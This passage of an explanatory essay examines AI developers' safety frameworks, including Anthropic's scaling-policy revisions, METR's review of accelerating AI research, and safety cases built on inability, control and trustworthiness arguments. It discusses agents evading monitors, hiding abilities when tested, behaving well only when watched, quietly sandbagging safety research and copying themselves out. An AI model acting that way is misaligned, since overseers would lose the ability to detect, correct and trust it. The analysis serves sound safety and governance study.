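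ln 6 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years,

or about ten months. If progress became twice as fast, it would last five.

The sixfold buffer was hard to apply because nobody knew how to locate a point six times below a dangerous ability. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to estimate informally how further progress would affect the test results.

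For a while, Anthropic's policy still put the burden of proof on the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Criticality analysts follow a similar rule when they have too little data.

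Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The current version instead recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet this standard alone because, it reasons, if one careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. It does promise to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards and it does not yet match them.

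Nathan Calvin, who works for an AI policy group, criticized Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei replied by pointing to costly precautions the company had taken anyway, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biological questions. These precautions are evidence of good intentions, but a company can drop a voluntary precaution more easily than a published commitment.

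OpenAI and Google DeepMind also moved away from fixed multiples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the 2025 versions of their and other companies' frameworks with the EU Code's requirement for measurable thresholds.

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: test at every fourfold rise in effective compute or every three months, with a sixfold buffer | July 2026: publish a risk report every three to six months, with no fixed buffer |
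| Google DeepMind | 2024: aim to test at every sixfold rise or three months of fine-tuning, with an "adequate" buffer | September 2025: set alert thresholds meant to trip before a model can reach a dangerous level between tests |
| OpenAI | 2023 draft: test at every doubling of effective compute | April 2025: test major releases against "indicative" scores that prompt a closer look |

The change was reasonable because developers can now make a model much more capable after its main training with little extra computing power, so testing only at set multiples of compute can miss the improvement. But an outsider could have checked whether a company tested at every fourfold rise in compute, whereas it is much harder to check whether an alert threshold is low enough.

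### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

One of Anthropic's thresholds is still numerical, and covers AI that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or that doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so ninefold annual growth in effective compute would become 81-fold. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

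In November, METR reported on a review of internal data that Anthropic had supplied over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the speedup. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

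*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives METR's estimate as a wide range, roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold looks already crossed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

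In this case, a criticality analyst would treat the limit as exceeded until better data arrived, because the central estimate is at the limit and the upper end of the range is well above it. Under Anthropic's policy, the company itself decides whether the threshold has been crossed. If it has, and the company has removed important information from its public risk report, an outside review is mandatory.

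### Claims, arguments and evidence

When a rule gives no figure for the margin, the developer has to persuade people that the margin is large enough. Hazardous industries usually make this argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Offshore oil followed after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to identify the dangers of their own installation and convince a regulator that they had dealt with them, and a general checklist could not do that.

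*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. For a uranium storage rack, the claim might be that the rack stays subcritical when flooded. The evidence is the computed k and the code's record on critical experiments. The argument is that the rack resembles those experiments closely enough for the code's errors on them to indicate its error on the rack.

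Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the safety case format to advanced AI in 2024 and proposed four types of argument. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write code and run experiments on the company's servers. The company's main claim is that the agent will not sabotage its safety research over the next six months in a way that leads to catastrophe. The company could support this claim with one or more of the four types of argument.

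| Argument | Claim about the agent | Possible evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It is too weak to do serious damage | It fails at sabotage even after testers train it to try | It is hiding its ability, or a new tool makes it stronger |
| Control | It could do damage, but the safeguards would stop it | A test team playing a hostile agent cannot get past the monitors | The real agent finds a route that the team missed |
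| Trustworthiness | It could do damage, but it won't try | It behaves well in varied tests, and studies of its internal workings find no hidden goals | It behaves well only when it suspects a test |
| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe | The adviser has a good record on similar questions | The adviser shares the agent's faults |

Inability is the simplest argument, but every gain in capability weakens it. An argument from control can replace it for a time. If the agent becomes able to evade its monitors, the company has to rely on trustworthiness, which is much harder to test, or on the opinion of another AI.

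Arguments can have common-cause failures too. An agent that recognized when it was being tested could hide its abilities in the inability tests and behave perfectly in the trustworthiness tests.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published several documents that resemble safety cases and state their conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued through numbered claims, starting with expectations based on earlier models and training methods. A later Anthropic assessment rated the overall risk as very low but higher than before.

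In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the summer's cybersecurity incidents (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Its report covered Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model that the company did not plan to release.

The August report divides misalignment into types and assesses how likely each is, how much harm it would do and how likely the safeguards are to fail. Anthropic has already observed some misalignment but expects little harm from it. The report rates the likelihood of severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything a model does as "very low". Anthropic is less confident that it could limit the damage in that case, so this part of the argument depends mostly on such misalignment not existing.

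The most important claim is that the models are unlikely to be able to plan and act against their overseers without leaving signs. If that is true, finding no signs is good evidence. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is severely misaligned, and monitoring would reveal the problem nine times out of ten. A clean record lowers the suspicion to

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

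If the model hid the problem so well that monitoring would reveal it only one time in five, the same clean record would lower the probability of a problem only from 10% to 8.2%. The 10% and the detection rates are invented. Anthropic acknowledges that one form of misalignment, quietly putting less effort into safety research, is hard to detect. Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the records of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute.

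Anthropic also expects that a misaligned model would usually need many attempts to do serious harm, that monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then step in. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of detection, 20 attempts would have a 98.8% chance of exposing the model. This argument is strong for a model that sabotages clumsily, but weaker for one that knows what the monitors miss, because its attempts would succeed or fail together. It also gives little assurance against harm that takes only one attempt. Anthropic addresses irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, in a separate argument.

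According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and retroactively raised its rating for known weapons of that kind. It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because the models had reached the top of its best tests. A test that every new model passes can no longer be used to measure how far a model is from the threshold.

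thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for disclosing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself. This is a real advantage of publishing the whole argument. The ratings themselves are harder to use. One reader might take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, and the words don't show how much the risk grew between "very low" and "low".

### What safety engineers object to

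Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the method. In older industries, engineers begin the case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly write one at the end, to justify a release. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design. Passing a test is only one part of an engine's safety case.

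They also find mistakes in how AI researchers build their arguments. One published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with test results, but gives no argument for why those results are enough. They object to splitting a case into separate parts for training and release, because decisions in training affect what can go wrong later. They also reject the suggestion that a company's safety culture matters mainly for weaker systems, arguing that, if anything, it matters more for powerful systems that nobody fully understands.

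Their broader worry is "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms what its writers already believed. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

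In a related criticism, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that asking developers to argue for safety distorts their thinking and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. Clymer and colleagues suggested having someone write an opposing "risk case". Feakins and colleagues reply that the British defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. That may be a good reason to reject them for aircraft, which their makers usually understand, but it is less persuasive for AI, where an opponent might find dangers that the developer has no incentive to look for.

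Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the safety of computer systems, argued in 2024 that traditional assurance requires an almost complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for neural networks. They propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can verify. This works well for a controller with a few physical limits but is harder for a general-purpose agent, because a system that can recognize harmful code or a misleading research result may itself have to be an AI.

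Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that companies that build on someone else's model may not control when it changes. They propose safety cases that update automatically as new test results come in. That would keep the evidence current, but somebody would still have to notice when a new ability had invalidated the argument.

Anthropic's current policy addresses some of these objections. Under it, the company issues reports at regular intervals that cover models used only internally and review earlier decisions. The company also promises to investigate the case for risk as well as the case for safety. It says it sets no fixed requirements because lists of future safeguards proved too rigid, but admits that developers may therefore differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

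### Putting a number on confidence

One simple way to judge how likely a safety case is to be right is to add up the doubts about each of its claims. If the case needs four claims to be true, and an expert is 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false is at most 4 × 5%, or 20%. The expert can therefore be at least 80% confident in the whole case, even if nobody understands how the claims are related.

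The same sum shows how hard it is to justify high confidence. To be 99.9% sure of a case with 20 essential claims by this method, the expert could have a doubt of only 1 in 20,000 about each claim. Few people can tell a doubt of that size from one ten times larger. The result also doesn't account for the possibility that the document is missing an essential claim.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen more elaborate methods in 2017 and found examples in which each gave an implausible answer. In 2025 Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a safety case arguing that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks. This was difficult, but it exposed weak points that they could then improve. Finding such weak points is probably the best use of these numbers for now.

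### Who checks the case

A certificate requires a finding by someone other than the builder, which current practice only partly provides. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. A full outside review is required only when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps govern the company asks for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements.

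METR reviewed the February report with access to unpublished material and found significant problems with the rigour of its argument. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." A finding like this from the NRC would hold up a licence, but METR has no such power. METR criticised Anthropic's argument, so the risk may still have been as low as Anthropic said.

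METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models, which they provide for free. Anthropic removed much of METR's November report on the pace of research, including some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining what was driving the acceleration would have helped other companies speed up too. Both points are fair, and together they are a good argument for a reviewer who can see everything and has the authority to act on it.

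Anthropic has committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. The NRC similarly keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. An embedded evaluator could notice changes between reports, perhaps including a classifier gap that would otherwise last eleven months. But resident inspectors work for a regulator that can shut a plant down, whereas a company can end a voluntary arrangement. Under the EU Code, signatories should give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe. This access does not extend to the company's internal decisions.

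Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. Peer review within the industry could be a step towards that. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, because they realized that one company's accident could ruin them all. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant every couple of years and report confidentially to its executives. A poor rating can raise the plant's insurance costs.

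AI companies share a similar interest, since one company's escaped agents can bring regulation on everyone, but their rivalry makes the nuclear industry's peer reviews harder to copy. Most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost little by showing a visiting engineer how they ran a reactor. An OpenAI engineer who reviewed Anthropic's research would see the information that McCandlish wanted to keep from competitors. The nuclear institute also had the NRC's backing, so a plant that ignored its peers could expect to hear from the regulator.
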